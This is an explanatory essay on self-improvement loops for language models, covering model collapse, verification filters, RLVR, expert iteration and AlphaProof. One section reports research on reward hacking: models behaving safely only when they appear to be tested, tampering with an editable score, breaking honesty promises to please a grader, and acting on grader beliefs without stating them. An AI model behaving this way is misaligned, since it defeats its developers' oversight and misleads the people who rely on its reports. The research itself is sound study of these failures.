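Suppose a model uses a certain method in 0.1 per cent of its solutions and produces 1,000 solutions as training data. The chance that none of them uses the method is 0.999^1000, or 37 per cent. If that happens, a new model that copied the data perfectly would never use the method, and neither would its successors. Rare methods disappear first, and over enough rounds, random losses like this would leave a single solution.

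Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, named this process *model collapse*. They trained a small Meta language model with 125 million parameters on a collection of Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. Later generations became worse at predicting the real articles. They produced more of the text that was likely under the original model, and also some that it would almost never have produced. When the researchers mixed a random 10 per cent of the original data into each round, the models' predictions worsened only slightly.

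These results worried people because a growing share of text on the internet comes from language models. Collapse is less of a threat to search followed by learning, because this method filters what it keeps. But collapse removes rare outputs first, and search relies on them. In the programming example from the first section, the step that led to a right answer initially had a probability of only 4 per cent.

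Feng and colleagues argued that a filter can prevent collapse even if it makes many mistakes. They analysed a simplified problem with two possible labels and unlimited data, and found a sharp threshold. The new model becomes perfect if the old model's error rate is below

1 / (1 + f / a)

and learns to get everything wrong if the error rate is above it. At the threshold, exactly half of the kept labels are wrong, as the formula for kept answers confirms. For the 95 and 5 per cent filter the threshold is 95 per cent, so a model that was right only 6 per cent of the time could still teach a perfect successor. Real training is less forgiving, since data is limited and most tasks have more than two possible answers.

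They then tested the idea on the eigenvalue calculations. Without a filter, a new model trained on 10 million of the old model's answers did worse than the old model, despite having 50 times as much training data. A perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. The new model overtook the old one with a filter that kept every right answer and about 54 per cent of the wrong ones. The formula implies that only about a third of its training data was right. The filter let wrong answers through at random, which is the easy case in the earlier table.

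A stronger model isn't necessarily a better filter either. Llama 3 wrote better news summaries than Llama 2, but when Feng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on its own summaries, using Llama 3 to choose them worked about as well as choosing at random. Using Llama 2's own probabilities worked better. They seem to have helped because they favoured articles that were easy to learn from, even though a model's own probabilities had failed as a filter on the eigenvalue task.

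Later work suggests that collapse can be avoided. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proposes keeping the original data and adding generated data to it. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that loops with no outside information degrade, but that every practical system can use some. The minimum amount needed is still unknown.

A filter doesn't fully protect variety, however. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations for how the probability of each solution changes during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). These equations resemble the *replicator equation* from evolutionary biology, in which a type's growth depends on both how common it is and how well it does. Suppose two methods always give the right answer, but the model uses one in 30 per cent of its attempts and the other in 0.3 per cent. In a group of 16 attempts, the rarer method has less than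 a 5 per cent chance of appearing. Most updates would therefore reinforce only the common method.

### What selection teaches

The odds formula applies to any trait of an answer, not just correctness. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's attempts have some trait, such as a very confident tone, and that attempts with it pass 60 per cent of the time while others pass 50 per cent. Each round of selection multiplies the odds of the trait by 60/50, or 1.2. If that advantage stayed constant, the trait would appear in 28 per cent of attempts after 20 rounds and 94 per cent after 40, even if nobody had meant to reward it.

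Choosing the highest-scoring answer, instead of any passing one, requires a more accurate filter. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes a trained judge give full marks to bad work. If a developer keeps the best of 100 attempts, the attempts include such an answer only 1 per cent of the time, and the extra attempts mostly help. With 10,000 attempts, they include one 63 per cent of the time, and with 100,000 almost always. More search therefore first improves the real quality of the chosen answer and then lowers it, while the judge's score keeps rising. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. According to the survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they optimised against learned judges. Training can reach the point where quality falls sooner than search alone, because it makes the phrase more common each time the phrase earns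 full marks.

Ordinary scores may not reveal that a model is exploiting a flawed reward. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models in four environments with flawed rewards. The models learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate their confidence in their answers, to copy text that scored well, and to tamper with a score they could edit. In some cases, normal performance stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common.

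A more general trick is to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether training encourages this, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, the two preferences were swapped. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

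| | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Later version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

The later version adhered much more closely to whatever it had learned about the grader. Its preference for the grader over users or developers also grew on average across 14 programming tests, while its preferences between other pairs of authorities changed little. A separate model that had learned to cheat on tests was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's wishes as the same model without that training.

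More training doesn't necessarily remove such a tendency. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model whose goal is to do the task and a model whose goal is to satisfy the grader give the same answers and pass equally often, so the filter doesn't change the odds of getting one rather than the other.

The result may not hold for all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and didn't find the effect. The models and their training differ in many ways, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

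Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a possible explanation. Its mathematical framework for measuring why a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward. If training covers a hundred kinds of task, a trick that works on one of them earns a reward in about one update in a hundred, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a toy model, similarly found that reward-seeking could take over from a very low starting probability if the training was varied enough. This is a difficulty for the loop, since varied training is also the obvious way to make it useful on more tasks.

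Developers who read a model's reasoning can miss such behaviour, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of attempts, but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent.

Zhang's filter recomputes the arithmetic in the written reasoning, so it also depends on what the model writes down. A solution with no arithmetic that the software can read passes this check automatically, as about a fifth of the solutions with right answers did in the first round. Zhang's five rounds still produced large gains, but much longer training against the same filter could teach a model to omit its working.

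## Whether the loop creates new ability or brings out what was there

A filter can only choose among the answers a model produces, so even a perfect filter doesn't guarantee lasting improvement. Premise 4 requires each round to bring new problems within reach. In May 2022, two writers on LessWrong disagreed about what limits this.

harsimony (2022), in *Bootstrapping Language Models*, imagined a model that writes short stories, trains on the best of them and repeats the process. On this view, the filter sets the ceiling. A judge who can't tell very good stories from extremely good ones can't push the model past very good.

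Gwern Branwen replied that this was too narrow and asked instead, "where is new information coming from?" In Go, it comes from the rules. They fit on a page, but they determine the result of every possible game, so a program can compute facts about good play that no person has ever known. The genders of French nouns can't be worked out by thinking. A person would have to see the words in use to learn that *table* is feminine and *bureau* (desk) is masculine.

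Gwern also offered an explanation for why models sometimes improve without new information. OpenAI had made a small version of GPT-3 much better at translating French by training it on translations from a larger version, although the sentences were too simple to teach it much French. Gwern thought the small model had already learned the French but had not reliably identified the task, which the examples made clear. Gwern called this "a trick that only works once". After the task is clear, the model's remaining mistakes come from what it hasn't learned.

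harsimony answered that self-play fits the filter view after all, with the opponent as the filter. An opponent that the program always beats, or never beats, teaches it nothing, much as Shulman argued. Gwern replied that this depends on the learning method. A program that looks only at results gets nothing from a long run of defeats, but one that studies the winner's moves gets about 80 examples of excellent play from each game.

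The two views are compatible, since a filter is one way for information to get into the model, though it may let in very little. A pass or fail verdict carries at most one bit, so the verdicts on R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most about two-thirds of a megabyte. The model's large improvement on AIME must therefore have come mostly from what the base model had already learned, or from what it worked out during its attempts. The dispute over language models is about which of these it was.

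### What would count as new ability

An experiment can distinguish creating an ability from bringing one out only if it fixes a number of attempts in advance, say 1,000. Training *brings out* an ability if the starting model could already solve problems that require it, with sound reasoning, within that many attempts. Training *creates* an ability if the starting model couldn't do this, but the trained model can solve such problems in a few attempts, also with sound reasoning and on problems it didn't train on.

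Without a fixed number, almost nothing would count as new, because unlimited attempts would eventually produce nearly any answer.

The hard cases fall between creating an ability and bringing one out. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half of the time. It then finds the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the chance for each step to 90 per cent, the model finds the proof in 12 per cent of attempts. A researcher studying what the model learned could fairly say that training brought out an existing ability, because the model could already do each step. But someone who needs the proof would call the ability new, since few people would pay for a million attempts.

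Premise 4 depends on what the next search can find. A 60-step proof of the same kind would have taken the base model about 10^18 attempts, but it takes the trained model about 560. So a loop could keep going even if it only ever used individual steps that the base model could already produce.

With 16 attempts per question, however, a solution the model finds once in a million attempts appears in only about one in 62,500 groups of attempts, so the improvement has to come from easier problems that use the same steps.

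### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that training only brings out ability the model already had. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the tasks covered mathematics, programming and questions about images.

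The trained models did better than the base models they started from with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

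Yue and colleagues also followed a single training run on 2,000 competition problems and tested the model on 821 others.

| Updates | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Unseen problems, 1 attempt | Unseen problems, 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
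| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Average accuracy can rise while the number of solvable problems falls, because training pushes success rates towards the extremes. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems in 1 per cent of attempts. With 256 attempts at each problem, it will probably solve about nine of them. If training raises five of the success rates to 50 per cent and lowers the other five to zero, average accuracy rises from 1 to 25 per cent, but the model can't solve more than five of the problems, however many attempts it makes.

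Losing these rare successes is a problem for the loop, because the next round of search depends on them. The loss is partly due to the trained model's attempts being less varied. When Yue and colleagues made its choices random enough to match the base model's variety, it solved somewhat more problems with many attempts, but still fewer than the base model. Training on 32 attempts per question instead of 8 also helped a little.

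Learning from a stronger model had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This is relevant to Gwern's question about information, since DeepSeek-R1's answers contained methods that the smaller model wouldn't have found by itself.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same pattern on easier problems. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29.

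Yue and colleagues suggest that language models differ from Go programs in two ways. First, there are vastly more possible texts than Go moves, so learning from random weights is hopeless, and training has to start from a model that has already learned from human writing. Second, the patterns this model has learned determine what it tries. Most attempts that depart from those patterns are nonsense, so training on pass or fail makes the model less likely to produce such attempts.

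Their training run was short, though, at about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero used. They left open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model.

### When the answers can be guessed

Allowing many attempts also rewards guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts on 64 per cent of problems. If it could narrow each answer down to 100 possibilities, it would be right at least once on practically all of them. A model that reasons carefully but always makes the same mistake scores zero. So a base model's high score at 1,024 attempts may partly measure how varied its guesses are.

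To check whether the base model was only guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest problems. In school mathematics, there were 25 problems that the model had solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. On AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, 5 out of 6 had a sound solution, leaving aside one unclear case. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing rarely works.

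Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked the reasoning on a much larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, and counted a problem as solved only if an attempt had both the right answer and reasoning judged sound by a model with 8 billion parameters. The trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 by this measure, all the way to 1,024 attempts. When only the answer had to be right, the base model caught up as before. AIME 2025 is the better test because it took place after the base model's training data ended.

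The gap was much less clear on two easier sets of problems, which the base model could solve with sound reasoning within a few attempts, and the trained model did not improve on the Minerva problems. The result also depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and checked some verdicts by hand, but the judge was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and might favour solutions written in that style.

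They also offer a mathematical reason to expect better reasoning. Let c be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. With large groups of attempts, the average advantage of a sound attempt under GRPO, the training method DeepSeek used, is

(1 − c) × (α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. This is positive whenever sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to give the right answer. With c = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, sound attempts get an average advantage of +1.46 and flawed ones −0.36. Training therefore tends to favour sound reasoning even though the check looks only at answers. But if c is zero, there are no sound attempts to favour. The formula explains how training makes good reasoning more common, and doesn't show that it can produce reasoning the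 model never samples.

### Sharpening

A model can improve even without a check on its answers. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this *sharpening*, which means shifting a model's probability towards the responses it is most certain of. This works if the responses it is more certain of also tend to be better. The model then has what the paper calls hidden knowledge, meaning that it would score its best response highly but rarely produces it, because finding that response among so many possible texts takes too much computation. Training can do this computation in advance, so that the model produces such responses directly.

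One way to sharpen is to raise each response's probability to the fourth power and rescale the results to add up to 1. If the right response has a probability of 30 per cent and five wrong ones have 14 per cent each, sharpening raises the right one to 81 per cent. If the right response instead has 20 per cent, one wrong response has 40 per cent and four others have 10 per cent each, sharpening cuts the right one to 6 per cent. Repeating the process would take the right response to nearly 100 per cent in the first case and nearly zero in the second. Sharpening would then have almost no further effect, which matches Gwern's description of a trick that works only once.

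RLVR has an advantage over sharpening because its check comes from outside the model. If the model samples a low-probability answer that is correct, RLVR raises that answer's probability, whereas sharpening would lower it further.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested whether sharpening could account for what RLVR does. The accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent after reinforcement learning. Sharpening the original model with the same fourth power improved its accuracy on easier problems by 2 or 3 points but did not consistently improve it on AIME. Some of the failure may be practical, since the sharpened model more often repeated itself or ran out of space before answering.

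They then ran the original and trained models side by side. The original model wrote the text, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the trained model chose the token. It chose only about 4 per cent of the tokens, but accuracy rose to 18.4 per cent, which recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from training. Some of these choices had little to do with mathematics. Making the original model start every answer with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35 per cent of the gain by itself.

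The later choices mattered more, adding another 5.2 percentage points. Inserting the original model's most likely token at such points instead added only 1.5 points over the opening word alone. So the trained model had learned to make some choices that the original would not normally make, but the original could do almost everything that followed from them.

The mixed system also kept more variety, solving 67.5 per cent of the problems with 256 attempts, against 61.4 per cent for the trained model. Mixing the models can therefore recover at least some of the coverage lost in reinforcement learning and keep most of the accuracy, but running two models at once takes too much compute to be practical.

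### Longer training and a known starting point

*ProRL* (2025) is the main challenge to the view that RLVR only brings out existing ability. Liu and colleagues trained for much longer than earlier experiments had. According to Wen and colleagues, the model showed new patterns of reasoning but lost some coverage at large numbers of attempts. Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had used too narrow a range of problems and stopped before real exploration began.

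In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared a later version of that model and 19 others with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics. The starting models already wrote long chains of reasoning, which often hit a length limit. Yang therefore divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the limit, being right more often when finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part, called *reach*, is calculated after subtracting the starting model's score on problems that the trained model always gets wrong.

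Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. For the later version of ProRL, the whole gain in physics at its training limit of about 8,000 tokens came from finishing answers within that limit. Where the starting models already had enough tokens to finish, the gain came mostly from reliability.

Eight failed attempts are too few to show that a model cannot solve a problem, because a model that solves it 20 per cent of the time will fail all eight about one time in six. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and the difference held up for only five of them (3.5 per cent). The test favoured finding new ability but still found very little. However, 18 of the 20 models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and all of them started from models that had learned to reason from stronger ones, which may have left less for reinforcement learning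 to add.

It is hard to know what an ordinary language model's training data contained. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on an invented system of rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a". The model first learned from examples that applied one rule at a time. During reinforcement learning, it then had to reduce long strings to a single target letter, and was rewarded only if it ended with the right letter and used the required format.

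The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the model's limit of 256 tokens, so it had to find shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a", which combines the two rules above. The original model solved none of 32 problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts at each, which implies an average success rate below about 1 in 11,000, at 95 per cent confidence. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts.

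The reward depended only on the final letter, so the model could also have earned it with invalid shortcuts, but Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step against the rules. Most of the shortcuts that the trained model used were valid, and it reused the same ones on many problems. Combined shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 rounds of training, so a shorter experiment would have shown the model only getting better at what it already did. They became more common than single rules after about 12,500 rounds.

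Training only on successful attempts improved the model faster at first and then levelled off. A successful attempt could contain a harmless invalid step, and this method taught the model to copy the whole attempt. GRPO also lowers the probability of steps that are more common in failures, so the model kept more valid shortcuts and fewer invalid ones.

By the definition above, this is new ability. It is also the kind Gwern's argument allows, because the shortcuts follow from rules the model already knew, as good Go moves follow from the rules of Go. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result when they trained the language model Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. After training, it found valid short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training. It also applied them to a pattern that its training had never required. These results show that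 RLVR can create ability, but both tasks reward shortcuts unusually directly, so the results don't show how often it does so in ordinary mathematics.

### What happens over successive rounds

A loop that creates new ability once may still stop doing so in later rounds. *OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) used expert iteration to adapt a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover from competition problems to optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best value of something. After two rounds, the share of 400 test problems that the model proved rose from 13.25 to 28.75 per cent with one search, and from 32 to 50 per cent with 32 searches. The second increase means the model gained coverage as well as reliability, at least up to 32 searches.

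The largest gain came in the first round, and later rounds added less and less. Li and colleagues think the early rounds solved the easy and moderate problems and left those with longer proofs, where one wrong step is more likely to ruin the attempt. The prover's own searches weren't its only source of new mathematics, because the training material also included formal versions of two textbooks and nearly 7,000 translated problems.

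*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) shows more directly where the gains stop. It describes 27 kinds of simulated investigation in which a model chooses experiments and then gives a final answer, such as which component of a circuit is faulty. A 9-billion-parameter model went through three rounds of expert iteration on twelve of them, then four rounds on a wider range. Its success rate on the original twelve rose from 9.0 to 14.8 per cent.

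The central group contains fifteen kinds of investigation, including three that the model never trained on. The model improved on all ten where it had succeeded at least occasionally before training, but barely improved on the five where it had never succeeded. One of those five was finding a hidden rule. The model learned to solve three-quarters of the introductory problems of this kind but still none as hard as those in the test, so a few easier problems are evidently not always enough for a model to learn to solve harder ones.

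Training also improved results partly by teaching the model the right format, which is simpler than reasoning. This was most of what it learned in the kind of investigation with the largest gain, where the original model had ended 59 per cent of its attempts with an invalid action. The average gain across the other eleven kinds was 3.4 percentage points.

Lorup then tried online reinforcement learning, which also learns from failures, on a separate task about replicating laboratory findings. The success rate rose from 22.1 per cent to 57.9 per cent after 8 updates, 64.6 per cent after 12 and 72.1 per cent after 16. Each update used 24 new problems, so the model never ran out of problems to learn from. These results can't be compared fairly with those from expert iteration, because the tasks differed and this model started with many more successes to learn from. The improvement also didn't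 carry over to a related task about comparing measurement methods, where the same model's success rate went from 14.1 to 12.5 per cent, which is no clear change.

### Problems that the model sets itself

Shulman suggested having a model write its own problems when a fixed list runs out. *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues, did this for programming, and also trained the problem setter to write problems that would be difficult for the current solver.

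*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) combined the idea with a much stricter filter. The setter writes a formal specification, a precise statement of what a program must do for every permitted input. The solver writes a program together with a proof that it meets the specification, and software checks the proof.

The solver, a 3-billion-parameter model, makes ten attempts at each problem. The system labels the problem easy, medium, hard or impossible according to how many attempts succeed, and shows the setter a mixture of labelled problems when prompting it for new ones. The solver then trains on one verified solution to each problem it has solved. Each round starts again from the original model's weights, so only the collection of problems and solutions accumulates from round to round.

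The comparison below uses two sets of programming problems. The trained models had practised on the first set, which supplied the starting problems without their solutions. The second set was new to them.

| | First set, 1 attempt | First set, 10 attempts | New set, 1 attempt | New set, 10 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training, 50 examples in the prompt | 24.1% | 63.4% | 6.5% | 24.6% |
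| Expert iteration on the starting problems | 34.5% | 63.4% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Expert iteration with self-made problems | 65.6% | 80.1% | 25.3% | 41.5% |

On the first set, expert iteration on the fixed problems clearly seems to have brought out existing ability, because it raised the score for one attempt and left the score for ten unchanged. Adding self-made problems raised both scores, but the original model might still have caught up if given enough attempts, since ten is far fewer than the 1,024 that Yue and colleagues used.

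The solver did much better when Wilf and colleagues spread the self-made problems over several rounds. With 1,000 problems in total, it scored 21.0 per cent on the first set after one round and 42.3 per cent when the problems were divided among five. With 4,000, it scored 28.0 and 46.9 per cent, so 1,000 problems over five rounds did better than 4,000 in one. This is good evidence that each solver helped produce better training material for the next, although the longer runs also gave the solver more chances at the earlier problems.

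More problems per round also helped, but with diminishing returns. Going from 4,000 to 32,000 problems raised the score on the first set from 59.5 to 74.3 per cent, about 5 points per doubling. When the solver practised on the second set's own problems, going from 1,000 to 32,000 raised its score on that set from 22.3 to 44.3 per cent, just over 4 points per doubling.

Wilf and colleagues also removed parts of the system. Without the proof check, the score on the first set fell from 65.6 to 31.8 per cent. It fell to 55.0 per cent when they gave the setter the same examples every time, which made its problems less varied, and to 60.2 per cent without the difficulty labels. The setter controlled difficulty only loosely. The solver succeeded on 55 per cent of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36 per cent of attempts at those meant to be hard.

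The checker verifies that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification was worth writing, so a setter could produce endless variations on problems the solver can nearly solve already. The gains on the new set suggest that this didn't happen within five rounds. But on a third set, also new to the solver, the gain over expert iteration on fixed problems was smaller, and with ten attempts it could have been chance.

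These results bear on Gwern's claim, in another comment, that self-training gains had always run out after two or three rounds. Gwern thought self-training lacked a way to select new data, which games supply automatically, and allowed that theorem proving might be an exception. The claim has held up fairly well on fixed lists of problems. Singh and colleagues saw little improvement after the second round on mathematics and none after the first on programming, and OptProver's gains shrank quickly.

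It was too pessimistic as a general rule. When the filter also checked the reasoning, Zhang's model was still improving in its fifth round on a fixed list of problems. Rounds also vary in size. Singh and colleagues made 240,000 attempts per round on mathematics. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, equal to about 22 of those rounds, and improved far more than their model did. Self-made problems, which come closest to what Gwern said was missing, kept helping for all five rounds. AlphaGo Zero's first run, by comparison, had nearly 200 rounds.

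## Mathematical proof and program discovery

Outside games, filters come closest to perfect in formal proof, so it best shows what search followed by learning can do when the filter doesn't limit the results. When Wilf and colleagues removed the proof check from their system, its score fell by more than half.

### What a proof checker accepts

Most of this research uses Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A user states a theorem as a goal and applies *tactics*, short commands that turn the goal into simpler goals, until no goals are left.

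Suppose the goal is to prove that for every whole number n there is a prime larger than n. One useful tactic introduces p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all the numbers from 1 to n. This leaves two goals, that p is prime and that p is larger than n. The first is true by definition. The second is true because every number from 2 to n divides n!, so dividing n! + 1 by any of them leaves a remainder of 1. Lean can check each of these steps, but it can't suggest n! + 1, the expression the proof depends on. OpenAI found that an early Lean prover it had built learned to produce original expressions of this kind during training.

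The tactics build a complete record of the argument, and a small core program called the *kernel* checks that record. A language model's bad guess can make an attempt fail, but it can't get an invalid proof accepted unless the kernel has a bug. The two obvious ways to cheat are to use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing piece of proof, and to add new axioms. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) blocked both by rejecting proofs that contained the placeholder and allowing only Lean's three standard axioms.

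The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a translator leaves out "greater than 2", the statement is false, because 2 isn't the sum of two primes. If the translator writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes", the statement is trivially true. And if the assumptions contradict each other, for example by requiring a number to be both above 5 and below 3, any conclusion follows. Lean would accept a correct proof or disproof in each case, but we would learn nothing about Goldbach's conjecture from it. Hubert and colleagues found false statements and contradictory assumptions in miniF2F, a standard benchmark of competition problems, and had to correct them.

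Translating the proof can also be a large project. According to Epoch AI, an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to a geometry problem of Paul Erdős took 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised.

### How AlphaProof gets its problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (Hubert and colleagues) applies AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean. A prover needs many different statements to prove, unlike self-play in Go, where every game can start from the same empty board. People had written relatively few such statements in Lean.

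DeepMind therefore trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate problems. Experts first translated about 2,500 by hand. The model then practised on problems with a known correct translation, and an early version of AlphaProof tried to prove that the model's translation was equivalent to the expert's. DeepMind trained the model on the successful attempts and repeated the process. This training also combined search with learning, using a proof checker to filter the attempts.

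The finished translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem. In a test on 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, it translated 60 per cent correctly, but only a third of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. These errors mattered much less for training than they would for someone who wanted to prove a particular theorem, because a wrong translation is still a precise statement that is either true or false, and a valid proof of it still contains steps to learn from.

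### How AlphaProof searches

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It first learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then from 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs, so unlike AlphaGo Zero, it didn't start from scratch. It takes the current goals as input, proposes six tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.

The tree search chooses between tactics with nearly the same formula as AlphaGo Zero. The average value of a tactic, Q, now depends on the estimated number of steps left:

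Q = 0.99^(steps left − 1)

A goal one step from completion has a value of 1, a goal ten steps away has a value of 0.91, and a goal a hundred steps away has a value of 0.37, so the search favors short proofs.

Lean removes two of the difficulties that DeepSeek had with tree search on ordinary text. An invalid tactic fails as soon as Lean runs it, and when two differently worded tactics lead to the same goals, AlphaProof merges them. The search can therefore return to the same position thousands of times, which a search through a language model's reasoning almost never does. The number of possible tactics is still unlimited, so AlphaProof samples more of them at positions the search keeps revisiting. With Hubert and colleagues' settings, it samples a second batch of six tactics for a goal after about 2,150 visits and a third after about 6,800.

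Some tactics split a goal into several, as in the example about primes, and the proof is finished only when all of them are proved. The search prioritizes the one it estimates to be hardest, since proving an easy goal is useless if another is impossible. If one goal needs 3 more steps and the other needs 12, the program counts 12 steps left instead of 15, which encourages it to divide proofs into parts of similar length.

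### Learning from proofs and disproofs

For each training attempt, AlphaProof receives a statement and a random instruction to prove or disprove it. A disproof is a proof of the statement's negation, so the network can learn from it in the same way. This makes bad translations useful for training. Many of them are false, and a system that only tried to prove statements would never succeed on those.

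The program that hands out statements prioritises those at the right level of difficulty, much as Shulman suggested. A statement has full priority if it is new, if AlphaProof has attempted it fewer than eight times, or if recent attempts include both successes and failures. Its priority drops to a tenth if the attempts keep failing, and to a thousandth after 12 successful proofs in a row. The program never hands out a statement again once AlphaProof has disproved it.

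The network trains on the steps of successful proofs and disproofs, and the system discards failed searches. This is a form of expert iteration. A tenth of the training data always comes from human-written proofs.

Training took about 80,000 TPU days, equivalent to running 4,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) for 20 days. Translating the problems took another 100,000 TPU days. AlphaProof's score on problems it hadn't trained on rose throughout training, whereas OptProver's gains shrank after the first round on a far smaller collection of problems. The final version of AlphaProof solved about 30 per cent of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations each. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with vastly more search.

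That last result is some of the best evidence for premises 2 and 4 outside games. Through training, the system kept what the searches had found and applied it to new problems, and it continued to do so for a long time. The improvement also went beyond needing fewer attempts, at least within the amounts of search that Hubert and colleagues tried.

### Practising for a single problem

If an ordinary search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof can train specifically for it. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then runs its whole training loop on the variants and the original problem, starting from the general network.

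For example, one Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality about four numbers that add up to 1. A variant might have only two numbers, or assume that some of them are equal. AlphaProof proves the full problem in two steps. It applies a known inequality between two kinds of average, then calls an automatic tactic with a few expressions as hints. A proof this short can still be very hard to find, because only a few of the possible hints work.

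The table gives AlphaProof's results on 258 past Olympiad problems and 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Neither set was in its training data.

| Computation per problem | Method | Olympiad | Putnam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 TPU minutes | Search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | Search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

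The best of the other systems in Hubert and colleagues' comparison had solved 5.3 per cent of the Putnam problems.

The table doesn't show how much of the later gain came from learning, because 500 TPU days is a thousand times the computation of the longest search. On the Olympiad problems, search gained about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation. If it had continued at that rate, it would have reached about 56 per cent with 500 TPU days, only slightly below the result with training. But search might well have levelled off first. A comparison with equal computation would settle the question.

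In July 2024, DeepMind tried AlphaProof on that year's Olympiad. Experts manually translated the five non-geometry problems. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof eliminated wrong ones by disproving them. On one problem, it disproved 99 per cent of the wrong candidates within ten minutes each.

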